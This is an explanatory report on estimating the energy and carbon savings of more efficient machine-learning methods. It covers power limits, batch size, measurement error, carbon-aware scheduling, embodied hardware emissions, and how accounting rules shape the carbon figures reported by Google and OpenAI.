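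Users can make a similar trade on a single chip by setting a power limit, which slows the chip whenever it would otherwise draw more. Krzywaniak, Czarnul and Proficz (2022), in *GPU power capping for energy-performance trade-offs*, trained six image classifiers on two types of Nvidia processor, the Quadro RTX 6000 and the V100, lowering the limit in steps of 5 watts. On the RTX 6000, whose normal limit is 260 watts, energy use was lowest at 120 to 130 watts, where the saving was typically 28.5% to 32.5%. A milder limit, chosen to minimise energy multiplied by time, mostly saved 25% to 28% and made training 4.5% to 15.4% slower. On the V100, a limit chosen the same way saved 23% to 27% and made training 13% to 21% slower. The operation count was the same at every limit and training took longer under these lower limits, so neither measure would have revealed the energy saving.

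These readings, too, exclude the rest of the computer. Suppose a limit cuts the chip's energy use by 26% but makes a run 10% longer. The chip then draws about 67% of its former power. If the chip originally drew 260 watts and the rest of the computer draws 200, a one-hour run used 460 watt-hours without the limit. With the limit, the same run takes 1.1 hours at about 375 watts and uses 412 watt-hours, so the whole computer uses only about 10% less energy.

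Batch size creates a similar trade-off when a model serves users. A larger batch uses less energy per token, but each user waits longer for the next token. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) lets its own users set a maximum delay, then recommends the settings that use the least energy within it. Chung and colleagues followed its method and measured the energy use of graphics processors with a software tool called Zeus. They did not vary power limits, which also trade time against energy, but they cite the 2023 paper that introduced Zeus as work on that approach.

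Spreading a model over more B200 processors at the same batch size always raised the energy per token, although it made responses faster in 81% of cases. Adding processors can lower the energy per token when memory limits the batch size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had room for a batch size of only 64 on one H100 but could run with 2,048 on two, and its lowest energy per token fell by 68%.

A change in the model itself can also affect time and energy differently. Chung and colleagues compared models in a 16-bit format with versions in an 8-bit format called FP8:

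| Batch size | Cases in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy per token | Median change in time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +7% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −11% |

With large batches, the typical time saving from the 8-bit versions matched the energy saving. With medium batches, the 8-bit versions were usually faster but used about as much energy as the 16-bit versions, so a developer who inferred the energy saving from the time saving would have claimed one that did not exist. Chung and colleagues attribute this partly to the processor's ability to do more 8-bit than 16-bit arithmetic per second, which means the same batch leaves more of its capacity unused.

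### When running time predicts energy well

If a machine draws steady power, its energy use is proportional to its running time, so timing a run works as well as metering it. Several studies found close to this relationship. *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* reports a correlation of 0.99 between time and energy, for both training and use. *Towards Green AI* (2026), which compared ways of quantizing the weights of language models, found correlations of at least 0.989 across three models and four benchmarks. It concludes that faster methods will almost always bring proportional energy savings.

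The correlation does not fully support that conclusion. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight line, but the line need not pass through zero. If every run used 50 watt-hours to start up and then 100 watt-hours per hour, time and energy would correlate perfectly, but halving a one-hour run would save 33% of the energy instead of 50%. The FP8 results also show that faster quantized models do not always use less energy.

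*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) gives a more useful result, an equation for one type of server:

energy in watt-hours ≈ (0.1 + 0.09 × number of graphics processors) × seconds

In watts, the server draws about 360 plus 324 for each processor in use. With a fixed number of processors, a 30% cut in running time therefore saves 30% of the energy. When the number of processors changes, the time saving is a misleading measure of the energy saving. For example, if two processors finish a job in half the time that one takes, the equation gives an energy saving of 26%.

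Running time also tracks energy less closely when jobs share a machine or run on several processors. *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning* (2026) found that training time tracked energy closely when models trained one at a time. When they trained in parallel, time correlated significantly with the graphics processor's energy in only 8 of 12 cases. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) found a rank correlation of only about 0.66 between running time and total energy for three versions of the language model Vicuna in many configurations, including ones that split the model across processors.

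The laboratory whose new method needs 30% fewer operations could therefore probably get a good estimate of the energy saving by timing both runs on the same machine with the same settings. A few power readings during each run would show whether the assumption of steady power holds.

### How energy measurements go wrong

A measured figure can also be wrong. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, attached an external meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100 processors. They trained 500 image classifiers on one of the processors and compared the meter's readings with those from Nvidia's command-line tool. The two correlated at 0.99 over a full training run, but at only 0.64 over a single epoch (one pass through the training data).

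The cause was infrequent sampling. The program was supposed to take ten readings a second, but in 39% of epochs it took ten or fewer in about 12 seconds. When Kocher and colleagues used the underlying software library directly instead of the command-line tool, the correlation for single epochs rose to 0.99. A method that is accurate for a whole run can therefore fail over a few epochs, which is a problem for anyone who measures a short stretch of training and extrapolates.

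Readings from the graphics processor alone leave out much of the power a machine draws. In this server, the graphics processor used for training drew between 146 and 305 watts, while parts that no built-in sensor covered drew about 800. If a method lowered the processor's draw from 300 to 210 watts without changing the running time, its sensor would show a 30% saving, but the external meter would show at most 8%. This server used only one of its four graphics processors, which makes it an unfavourable case for processor-only readings. Chung and colleagues, who also measured only graphics processors, cite estimates that these chips account for 50% to 70% of a data centre's power to justify doing so.

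Measuring only the graphics processor is more likely to mislead when a method moves work to other hardware. In tests by Chung and colleagues, models that took video as input had to wait for the server's main processor to prepare it. The delay raised the graphics processor's energy per token, while the main processor's energy was not counted. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* also warns that graphics processor readings cannot accurately predict total energy when several graphics processors exchange data and wait for one another.

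Software trackers use assumptions to fill these gaps. Kocher and colleagues found that the estimate from Code Carbon, a widely used tracker, was about 10% too low on their server, but only because two much larger errors nearly cancelled. The tracker estimates memory power from the amount installed, which gave 750 watts when the true figure was 12, and it leaves out the roughly 800 watts that no sensor covered. On a server with less memory, its estimate could be much further off.

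Batch size can also make an accurate reading unrepresentative. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, which publicly rates models, uses a batch size of one. Chung and colleagues object that this leaves the processor mostly idle and inflates the energy figures. Batch size could also change which method looks better, since the 8-bit models in their tests used more energy with the smallest batches and less with large ones. A batch size of one is the right test for a model that a single person runs on a laptop. For a busy online service, the relevant figure comes from a server handling its normal number of requests.

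### When a measured saving is separate evidence

If the laboratory's meter showed a 25% energy saving alongside a 30% cut in running time, the energy saving would be a separate result, provided the difference between the two figures is real.

Measurement error could produce a difference of this size. Krzywaniak and colleagues cite Nvidia's stated accuracy of ±5% for power readings. If the two readings were off by 5% in opposite directions, a true saving of 30% could appear as anything from 23% to 37%. Using the same machine and sensor for both runs removes much of this uncertainty, because an error that changes both readings by the same percentage cancels out in their ratio. Repeating the runs shows how much the result varies by chance.

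The baseline also needs settings as favourable as those of the new method. A power limit alone saved about 30% of the chip's energy in the RTX 6000 tests, and a larger batch saved 28% for Qwen 3. If the laboratory tuned these settings for its own method and left the baseline at the defaults, it could measure a large saving that the method did not cause. A fair comparison would give each method the settings that use the least energy while meeting the same limits on time and quality.

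If a method cuts both running time and metered energy by 30%, average power has not changed, which most readers would have expected on the same machine with the same settings. Measuring energy is more informative when the new method changes the precision, the batch size, or the number or type of chips, because these changes can alter average power.

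## Why the same energy saving yields different carbon savings

Metering both runs can settle how much energy the new method saves, but the carbon saving also depends on the electricity supply. Suppose the laboratory's meter confirms that a run takes 840 kWh instead of 1,200. The 360 kWh saved are worth 144 kg of emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 18 kg on one that emits 50. The percentage is 30% on either grid, provided that both methods run on the same one. If they run on different grids, the percentage changes too:

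| Baseline's grid | New method's grid | Emissions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 g/kWh | 400 g/kWh | 480 → 336 kg | −30% |
| 50 g/kWh | 50 g/kWh | 60 → 42 kg | −30% |
| 400 g/kWh | 50 g/kWh | 480 → 42 kg | −91% |
| 50 g/kWh | 400 g/kWh | 60 → 336 kg | +460% |

Energy falls by 30% in every row. The ratio of new emissions to old is the energy ratio times the carbon-intensity ratio, so in the last row it is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The new method emits more than the baseline whenever its grid is over 1.43 times as carbon-intensive as the baseline's.

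Most of the 91% cut comes from the cleaner grid. Moving the old method, unchanged, from the dirty grid to the clean one cuts emissions from 480 to 60 kg, or 88%. Switching to the new method saves only a further 18 kg.

A carbon figure based on the actual electricity supply contains information that an energy figure lacks about where, when and on what hardware the work ran. The method's designer may control none of these, and people who download the method will run it on whatever supply they have.

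### How much carbon intensity varies

Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, recorded the electricity that graphics processors used in 11 training runs. They calculated what each run would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's cloud during 2020, using marginal intensities (the emissions caused by one extra kilowatt-hour). A 36-hour run of BERT, an early language model, would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. They estimated that fully training a model with six billion parameters would take about 103,500 kWh and emit 21 to 78 tonnes, depending only on the region.

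Time mattered much less in the data. Within a region, emissions changed little from month to month. In the central United States, starting a six-hour job at midnight instead of six in the morning raised its emissions by up to 8%.

Carbon intensity varies more on other grids. *Efficiency Is Not Enough* plots it hourly from 2019 to 2023 for Denmark, London and Edinburgh. The averages are far apart, even for the two British cities, and intensity fluctuates widely in all three places, with sudden peaks. With the Danish data, the calculated emissions of the same set of image classifiers differ greatly depending on the start time, and on whether the calculation uses the intensity at that time or an average. A calculator that applies a yearly average would miss this variation.

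Cloud providers have not concentrated their data centres on clean grids. Chen and Zong (2026), in *CATS*, matched 140 existing and planned cloud regions in the United States, Europe and Australia with the marginal carbon intensities of their grids for 2022 to 2024. Half were on grids above about 540 grams per kilowatt-hour, and only 21% were below about 410. Nine of the 17 European regions added since 2022 were in that cleaner group, but none of the seven American regions added in that period were.

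Some data centres generate their own power. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy and emissions of commercial AI models, assumes by default that on-site gas generators supply the electricity and emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. With that supply, the laboratory's 360 kWh saving would avoid 230 kg of emissions. Users can change the assumption, which changes the estimated emissions from electricity in proportion to the emissions per kilowatt-hour but leaves the energy estimate the same.

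### What carbon-aware scheduling achieves

Carbon-aware scheduling means running flexible work where or when electricity is cleaner. It cuts calculated emissions without making the work more efficient.

Moving work usually saves more than delaying it. In *Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*, Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues simulated routing web requests to whichever Google data centre had the cleanest electricity that hour. When requests had to stay within the United States, emissions fell by at most 43% and each round trip took 32 milliseconds longer. Within Europe, the figures were 63% and 17 milliseconds. They also ran a small web service on Google's cloud for a client in Nevada and calculated its emissions from past carbon intensities. Allowing 10 milliseconds of extra delay let the service use Los Angeles, which cut emissions by 45%.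 Allowing 70 milliseconds let it use Ontario and Quebec, which run mostly on nuclear and hydroelectric power, and cut emissions by 94%.

Chen and Zong simulated a day of 600,000 requests to text, speech, image and video models in four American regions, each with 65 identical processors. Choosing the region where requests ran cut emissions by 27.5% without changing energy use, while choosing the hour cut emissions by about 2%. Most requests could wait only a few minutes. Video generation, which made up 1% of requests, was the only task that could wait as long as three hours.

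It is also hard for everyone to gain from moving work at the same time. In Chen and Zong's simulation, the cleaner regions filled up and the scheduler had to send the remaining work to dirtier ones. Hanafy and colleagues found that if all customers in the United States followed the cleanest electricity, peak demand in some regions could rise eightfold. A provider would have to build enough capacity for that peak or turn customers away.

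Training jobs can wait longer than requests from users. Dodge and colleagues tested two ways of delaying them: choosing the best start time and then running without a break, or pausing whenever the electricity was dirty. The table gives the average emission savings over 16 regions:

| Training run | Length | Best start within 24 hours | Pauses adding up to 24 hours | Pauses that may double the run |
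|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 201 | 0.4 hours | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuning | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT, full training | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Six-billion-parameter model (partial run) | 192 hours | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

A short job can run entirely during the hours when electricity is cleanest, but a job lasting several days runs through both cleaner and dirtier hours no matter when it starts. Changing the start time of the laboratory's 70-hour run would therefore save little carbon. These savings are upper limits because the calculation assumes that forecasts are perfect and that pausing a job uses no energy.

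Later estimates differ widely. Hanafy and colleagues report savings of up to 29.2% for batch jobs in California that can finish 24 hours late, again with perfect forecasts. *When to Train* (Rehman, 2026) describes a scheduler for training jobs that uses forecasts for the British grid, and reports savings of 28% to 34% under realistic conditions and over 50% under optimal ones.

Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDC-STEAM*, found much smaller savings by simulating whole data centres. They replayed records of real workloads from a Dutch research centre, an Italian supercomputer and a Google cluster, using carbon intensities from 158 regions. Their scheduler could hold a task for up to 24 hours to wait for cleaner electricity. On average, it cut emissions from electricity by 2.1%, 0.7% and 2.9% for the three workloads, and it delayed tasks at the Dutch centre by an average of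 14 hours.

They contrast this with savings of up to 40% in Sukprasert, Souza and colleagues (2023), *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting*, and give several reasons for the gap. Earlier studies often assumed perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity. These studies let each task move independently, although delayed tasks pile up in the same low-carbon hours and some then have to wait again. They also counted only the task's energy, leaving out servers that sit idle while it waits.

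Idle power alone can make a large difference to carbon savings. Suppose a server draws 10 kW when busy and 4 kW when idle, and an hour of work can run now, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or an hour later, at 200. Waiting halves the emissions during the job, from 4 kg to 2 kg, but cuts the server's emissions over both hours by only 25%, from 4.8 kg to 3.6 kg. If another job takes the vacated hour, the server is busy throughout and its total emissions don't change.

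The higher estimates may therefore fairly describe what one user can subtract from a job's calculated emissions, while the lower ones are probably a better guide to what a data centre would save. However, Niewenhuis and colleagues tested a simple policy, and they expect that more advanced scheduling could do better.

### When the lowest-energy choice is not the lowest-carbon one

Moving or delaying a job to use cleaner electricity often increases its energy use, which the discussion so far has treated as roughly unchanged. Emissions still fall if the carbon intensity of the electricity drops by enough. A schedule that uses 18% more energy, for example, emits less overall if carbon intensity is more than about 15% lower.

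Hanafy, Bostandoost and colleagues (2023), in *The War of the Efficiencies*, simulated several such trades using three years of hourly carbon intensities from Ontario. The simplest was to pause a 24-hour job during hours of high carbon intensity. Each pause uses extra energy, because the computer has to save the job's state and reload it later. With 5 to 15 minutes of overhead per pause, energy efficiency fell by at most about 6%, while carbon efficiency (the work done per unit of emissions) rose with later deadlines.

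A job can also pause when electricity is dirty and catch up on extra servers when it is clean, without finishing later. Servers that share a job spend some time waiting for one another, so each added server increases speed by less than the one before and the work takes more energy. For a job that divides well among servers, carbon efficiency rose by 68% (about 40% less carbon) while energy efficiency fell by 15% (18% more energy). For a job that divides less well, carbon efficiency rose by 34% (about a quarter less carbon) while energy efficiency fell by more than 25% (at least a third more energy). Adding more servers eventually stopped helping.

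Clock speed creates the same conflict between saving energy and cutting carbon emissions. A program limited by processor speed used the least energy at a steady 1.3 gigahertz, but its emissions were lowest when it ran at about 1.7 gigahertz in hours when electricity was clean and 1 gigahertz when it was dirty.

Hanafy and colleagues used modelled programs and assumed perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity, so their estimated savings are optimistic. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues later measured how real programs speed up on one to eight servers and combined the results with Californian carbon intensities, still assuming perfect forecasts. The schedules cut emissions from training the image classifier ResNet18 by up to 55%. They added 3% to computing time on average and 11% at most.

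Moving work can also raise energy use if the cleaner region has less efficient machines. Before their simulation with identical processors, Chen and Zong ran their main experiment with a mixture of four processor types in every region. They compared a scheduler that could move requests between regions with one that kept each request in its own region but chose the processor type with the lowest emissions. Moving requests cut emissions by a further 27.8% but used 16.3% more energy, because the cleaner regions ran short of efficient processors and the scheduler had to use less efficient ones. The average time to complete a request, including waiting, rose from 54 to 136 seconds.

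Comparing the two schedulers requires both energy and carbon figures. This scheduler would look worse on energy alone, and a carbon figure alone would leave out the extra electricity that someone has to generate and pay for.

### Emissions from making the hardware

Cleaner electricity does not reduce the emissions already released in making the hardware. These embodied emissions therefore become a larger share of the total as the electricity supply gets cleaner.

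Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, estimated both kinds of emissions for five generations of TPUs, the chips that Google designs for machine learning. Earlier studies had used rough stand-ins for the manufacturing emissions of such chips, for example 150 kg based on consumer hardware. For the newest chip in the study, the TPU v6e, embodied emissions are 692 kg, including its share of the host computer and the data centre building. Over six years of use, the totals are:

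| Carbon intensity | Emissions from electricity | Embodied emissions | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 g/kWh | 5,759 kg | 692 kg | 11% |
| 135 g/kWh | 2,141 kg | 692 kg | 24% |
| 50 g/kWh | about 790 kg | 692 kg | 47% |

The first intensity is the average for the grids that supply Google, and the second is Google's figure after crediting the clean electricity it buys. The last row applies the intensity of the laboratory's clean grid to the same energy use. All three rows use the same chip and workload.

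*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (Kim, Yoo and Chung, 2025) notes that many studies find electricity to be the main source of AI's emissions. That is true on most grids but not on the cleanest. *Efficiency Is Not Enough* reports an early estimate that embodied emissions made up 22%, or 11.2 tonnes, of the training emissions of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model released in 2022.

A more recent figure from France is about twice as high. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, examined the section of the Jean Zay supercomputer that uses Nvidia's H100 processors. French electricity emitted only 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Electricity accounted for 54% of the section's yearly emissions, and the other 46% came from manufacturing and small amounts of leaked refrigerant and diesel. Training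 the Lucie model took about 575,000 processor-hours, and its share of the emissions was 21 tonnes.

The rise from 22% to 46% may not reflect only change over time, because Léobet and colleagues count more equipment, including storage, power supplies and cooling, and describe the BLOOM accounting as partial. Their result also depends on how long the hardware lasts. They spread the emissions from manufacturing the computers over ten years, six of heavy use and four of lighter use. Spread over six years, manufacturing's share would be 52% instead of 46%. The grid's carbon intensity matters far more. With the same equipment and energy use on a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, manufacturing's share would be less than 5%.

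Batteries are another case where embodied emissions can reverse a result. A data centre can charge them when electricity is clean and draw on them when it is dirty. When Niewenhuis and colleagues simulated this in 158 regions, total emissions fell by 3% to 5% on average, depending on the workload. But they rose in about a third of the regions, because making the batteries emitted more than the cleaner electricity saved.

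Embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the hardware, also affect the percentage of carbon that a more efficient model can save. A shorter run is assigned a proportionally smaller share of them, but a method that saves energy by drawing less power, without shortening the run, leaves that share unchanged. If such a method used 30% less energy on the TPU v6e, total emissions would fall by 27% with electricity at 366 grams per kilowatt-hour but by only 16% at 50 grams. Even a shorter run prevents manufacturing emissions only if the owner eventually buys fewer machines.

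A method that saves energy by running longer saves even less carbon, because a longer run accounts for more of the hardware's embodied emissions. In the earlier example of a power limit, the whole computer used about 10% less energy but took 10% longer. If embodied emissions make up a tenth of the original total, emissions fall by about 8%. If they make up half, the increase in embodied emissions cancels the saving from electricity.

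## How accounting rules set the size of a carbon saving

A company can lower its reported carbon intensity by contracting for clean electricity, even if it runs the same work at the same place and time on the same hardware. Whether the contracts count depends on the accounting rule. The laboratory's 360 kWh counts as 144 kg of saved emissions under one rule and can count as zero under another.

### Location-based and market-based figures

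The Greenhouse Gas Protocol writes the rules that most companies use to account for their emissions. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, for example from its own generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers and customers, including the factories that make its hardware.

Under the Protocol's 2015 guidance, companies report two figures for Scope 2, both defined in GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where the company operates. The market-based figure uses the intensity of the electricity that the company has chosen to buy by contract, and companies must report it wherever such contracts exist.

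Many of these purchases are of certificates. A wind farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer then counts a megawatt-hour of its own use as free of emissions, and nobody else may use the same certificate. The purchase does not change the electricity that reaches the buyer's data centre.

Suppose the laboratory's grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and any electricity without a certificate counts at that rate. The location-based figure falls from 480 to 336 kg, or 30%, whatever the laboratory buys. The market-based figure depends on the certificates:

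| Certificates | Old method (1,200 kWh) | New method (840 kWh) | Market-based saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480 kg | 336 kg | 30% |
| For half of the electricity used | 240 kg | 168 kg | 30% |
| For 600 kWh with either method | 240 kg | 96 kg | 60% |
| For all of the electricity used | 0 kg | 0 kg | none |

The laboratory could also keep the old method, buy certificates for 1,200 kWh and report a 100% cut. Under the Protocol's rules, electricity without a certificate should count at the carbon intensity of the "residual mix", the electricity that nobody has claimed. This mix is usually dirtier than the grid average, so real figures would differ somewhat from these.

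Both the location-based and market-based figures can misstate a company's effect on emissions. A company that pays for a new wind farm may have cut emissions in a way that its location-based figure barely reflects. Buying certificates from a fifty-year-old dam lowers a company's market-based figure, even though the purchase has probably not changed emissions.

A location-based figure also depends on which average the company picks. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated the electricity use and power sources of 403 very large American data centres. The carbon intensity of that electricity was about 561 grams per kilowatt-hour, 52% above the national average of 369 grams. The laboratory's 360 kWh would correspond to 133 kg of emissions at the national average and 202 kg at the data-centre average.

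Location-based figures show differences between places. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) gives location-based emissions of about 0.4 grams in Sweden, 1.6 in Ireland, 2.5 in Germany and 3.2 in Texas for a typical request to the language model Kimi K3 on identical hardware. Berget AI is a Swedish provider and benefits from the comparison. Under market-based accounting, a competitor in Texas with enough certificates could report zero emissions for the same request.

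### Google's 33-fold and 44-fold reductions

In a widely quoted paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, and its carbon emissions by a factor of 44. In May 2025 the median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for idle machines and cooling, and caused 0.03 grams of emissions.

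To get the carbon figure, they multiply energy by Google's market-based factor and add a share of Scope 1 and Scope 3 emissions, mainly from making the hardware. The factor is an average over Google's data centres for the previous calendar year, so the May 2024 figure uses data for 2023 and the May 2025 figure uses data for 2024:

| Grams per kilowatt-hour | 2023 | 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
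| Location-based factor | 366 | 345 | 1.06 |
| Credit for clean electricity bought | 231 | 251 | |
| Market-based factor | 135 | 94 | 1.44 |

Energy use fell 33-fold, and the emissions factor for electricity fell from 135 to 94. Emissions from electricity therefore fell 47-fold (33 × 135/94), the figure that Elsworth and colleagues report. The other emissions fell 36-fold because each prompt occupied machines for less time.

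The overall reduction factor of 44 lies between the factors for electricity (47) and other sources (36). In May 2025, the median prompt caused 0.023 grams of emissions from electricity and 0.010 grams from other sources. Multiplying these by 47 and 36 gives 1.08 and 0.36 grams for a year earlier, so the total fell from 1.44 to 0.033 grams.

Elsworth and colleagues give no location-based result, but their figures are enough to calculate one. A prompt used about 7.9 watt-hours in May 2024, 33 times the later figure of 0.24 watt-hours. Emissions from electricity therefore fell from 2.90 grams per prompt, at 366 grams per kilowatt-hour, to 0.083 grams, at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour. This is a reduction by a factor of 35, and the factor is still 35 when the other emissions are added to both years.

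| Median prompt | May 2024 | May 2025 | Factor | Percentage cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 7.9 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 33 | 97.0% |
| Emissions, market-based | 1.44 g | 0.033 g | 44 | 97.7% |
| Emissions, location-based (calculated) | 3.26 g | 0.093 g | 35 | 97.1% |

Reductions by factors of 33 and 44 differ by less than one percentage point when expressed as percentages. Had Google's market-based emission factor stayed at 135, total emissions would still have fallen by a factor of about 34, so nearly all of the carbon saving comes from the energy saving. The location-based method gives a larger saving in grams, about 3.2 per prompt compared with 1.4, because it starts from a higher figure. A company could make its saving look larger by quoting the reduction factor from the market-based method and the grams from the location-based one.

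The part of the 44-fold reduction that does not come from energy or hardware reveals little about Gemini. Elsworth and colleagues attribute the lower market-based emissions factor to Google's clean electricity purchases and to where it ran its computing. Because the factor is a company-wide average, any other Google service would have received the same 1.44-fold improvement, even one whose software had not changed.

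Elsworth and colleagues attribute the factor of 33 to a 23-fold gain from better models and a 1.4-fold gain from keeping machines busier, but they do not hold the prompts or the quality of the answers fixed between the two dates. Their median is also unusual. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model that serves Gemini, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that serves the middle prompt.

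This median can change sharply when traffic moves between models. Suppose a large model uses 5 watt-hours per prompt and a small one uses 0.2. If the large model serves 51% of prompts, the median is 5 watt-hours. If its share drops to 49%, the median falls to 0.2, a 25-fold reduction, although the average over all prompts falls by only 4%. The paper doesn't indicate that such a shift produced most of the 33-fold reduction, but the published figures don't exclude it. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort an average. That is a good reason to use it to describe a typical prompt, but a weaker reason to use it to measure how much energy the service saved.

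### Comparing Google's figures with OpenAI's

OpenAI published its own figures on 9 December 2026. *Inference Water and Energy Use* (Chun, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the median query to ChatGPT or to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, used 0.33 watt-hours in July 2026, and that generating this electricity emitted 0.15 grams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given an average of 0.34 watt-hours in June 2025 without explaining what it covered.

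By the headline figures, a ChatGPT query uses about 1.4 times as much energy as a Gemini prompt but emits five times as much carbon. Much of the difference between those ratios comes from the accounting methods. Google lowers its carbon figure to account for the clean electricity it buys. For American sites, Chun and colleagues matched each request to the regional grid in the hour it ran, a more detailed form of location-based accounting.

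Their 0.15 grams cover electricity generation, so the matching Google figure is the 0.023 grams from electricity and not the total of 0.03. Changing one thing at a time leads from Google's number to OpenAI's:

| Calculation | Emissions from electricity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based: 0.24 Wh at 94 g/kWh | 0.023 g | |
| Google, location-based: 0.24 Wh at 345 g/kWh | 0.083 g | 0.060 g |
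| OpenAI's energy at the same factor: 0.33 Wh at 345 g/kWh | 0.114 g | 0.031 g |
| OpenAI, as published | 0.15 g | 0.036 g |

In this order, the switch from market-based to location-based accounting accounts for just under half of the 0.127-gram gap. If the energy difference is counted first, the switch applies to 0.33 watt-hours instead of 0.24 and accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Either way, the ratio between the companies' figures falls from more than six to 1.8 once both exclude clean electricity purchases.

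The last step in the table arises because 0.15 grams for 0.33 watt-hours works out to about 455 grams per kilowatt-hour, well above Google's 345. OpenAI's queries may run on grids or at hours with more carbon-intensive electricity, and 455 is below the average that Guidi and colleagues found for large American data centres. But the figure is rough, because the query with the median emissions need not be the one with the median energy use, so dividing one median by the other does not give the true intensity of the electricity.

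OpenAI rents its computers from cloud companies. If those companies buy clean electricity, a market-based figure for the same queries would probably be lower than OpenAI's 0.15 grams. Google's figure would be much higher, about the same as OpenAI's, if its 0.24 watt-hours came from on-site gas generators emitting the 640 grams per kilowatt-hour that Sustainable AI Group assumes.

Even the energy figures are not fully comparable. Google's covers text prompts in May 2025, while OpenAI's covers text, image and audio requests 14 months later. OpenAI's also includes Codex, where one query may start a long programming task. Chun and colleagues count networking equipment inside data centres, which Elsworth and colleagues leave out as negligible. Google's data come from its own machines, while OpenAI's combine a sample of 0.1% of queries with records from three cloud providers that account for more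 than a quarter of its capacity for serving users.

The two medians also measure different things. Chun and colleagues traced individual queries to the servers that processed them, so their median is the energy used by a query in the middle of the range. Google's median is the average for one model. If nine queries to a model use 0.1 watt-hours each and the tenth uses 1.5, the median query uses 0.1 watt-hours but the model's average is 0.24. On the same traffic, Google's method could give a much higher figure than OpenAI's. The difference between the companies' figures, 0.24 and 0.33 watt-hours, is too small to show which service is more efficient.

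### Average and marginal intensity

Location-based and market-based figures both divide up emissions that have already occurred. Accountants call this attributional accounting, and it suits a company's annual inventory, where all users' shares should add up to the total. A claim to have saved carbon, however, concerns how much less power stations emitted because the work used less electricity. Estimating that difference is called consequential accounting, and it requires the marginal intensity, which is the change in emissions from using one kilowatt-hour more or less.

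Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour, 700 from nuclear and wind plants with no direct emissions and 300 from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh. Total emissions are 120 tonnes, so the average intensity is 120 grams per kWh. If demand drops slightly, the operator turns down a gas plant, because the nuclear and wind plants cost almost nothing extra to run. The marginal intensity is therefore 400 grams per kWh. The laboratory's saving of 360 kWh counts as 43 kg at the average intensity, but it cuts the gas plant's emissions by 144 kg.

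An inventory could not use the marginal figure. If every user multiplied its consumption by 400 grams, the shares would add up to 400 tonnes, more than three times what the grid emitted.

The marginal intensity can also be far below the average. On a windy night, wind farms on a grid that burns a lot of coal may produce more power than the lines can carry, so operators switch some turbines off. Using more or less electricity near those wind farms then barely changes emissions. Moving a job from there to the grid with nuclear and wind power would look like a large cut when calculated from average intensities, but it would raise emissions in that hour.

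Using marginal instead of average carbon intensity changes the kilograms saved and every comparison between places or times, but not the percentage saved when the efficient method and its baseline run on the same grid at the same hours.

Marginal intensities are hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a grid would have emitted if demand had been different. Analysts use two main approaches. Some compare hour-to-hour changes in a region's emissions with changes in its demand. This shows how the grid has usually responded, but it may fail to separate the effect of demand from that of wind or sunshine. Others simulate how the operator chooses among power stations, which requires data on costs, breakdowns and transmission limits.

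Trade between regions makes both approaches harder because the plant that responds may be in another state or country. Reservoirs and batteries also make them harder because they can delay the effect of a saving. A hydroelectric plant that generates less this afternoon keeps the water and generates more tomorrow, when it may displace a different fuel. Measured average intensities have errors too, but anyone with a record of what each plant produced can check them, whereas a marginal intensity always depends on a model of events that did not happen.

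These methods also take the existing power stations as given. That is reasonable for a single training run, but a lasting change in demand affects which plants companies build and which they close. If a more efficient model lets a utility cancel a planned gas plant, the saving prevents that plant's emissions for decades. If the utility would have met the demand with new solar farms and batteries, the long-run carbon saving is much smaller, even if a gas plant reduces its output today.

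*Planning for the evolution of the electric grid with a long-run marginal emission rate* (Gagnon and Cole, 2022) compared three emission rates using a model of how the American grid might develop. The long-run marginal rate, which accounts for changes in construction, predicted the effect of a lasting change in demand better than the average or short-run marginal rate. The study checked these predictions against another simulation because the comparison can't be made on a real grid. A long-run rate also depends on forecasts of fuel prices, technology and policy, which may be wrong.

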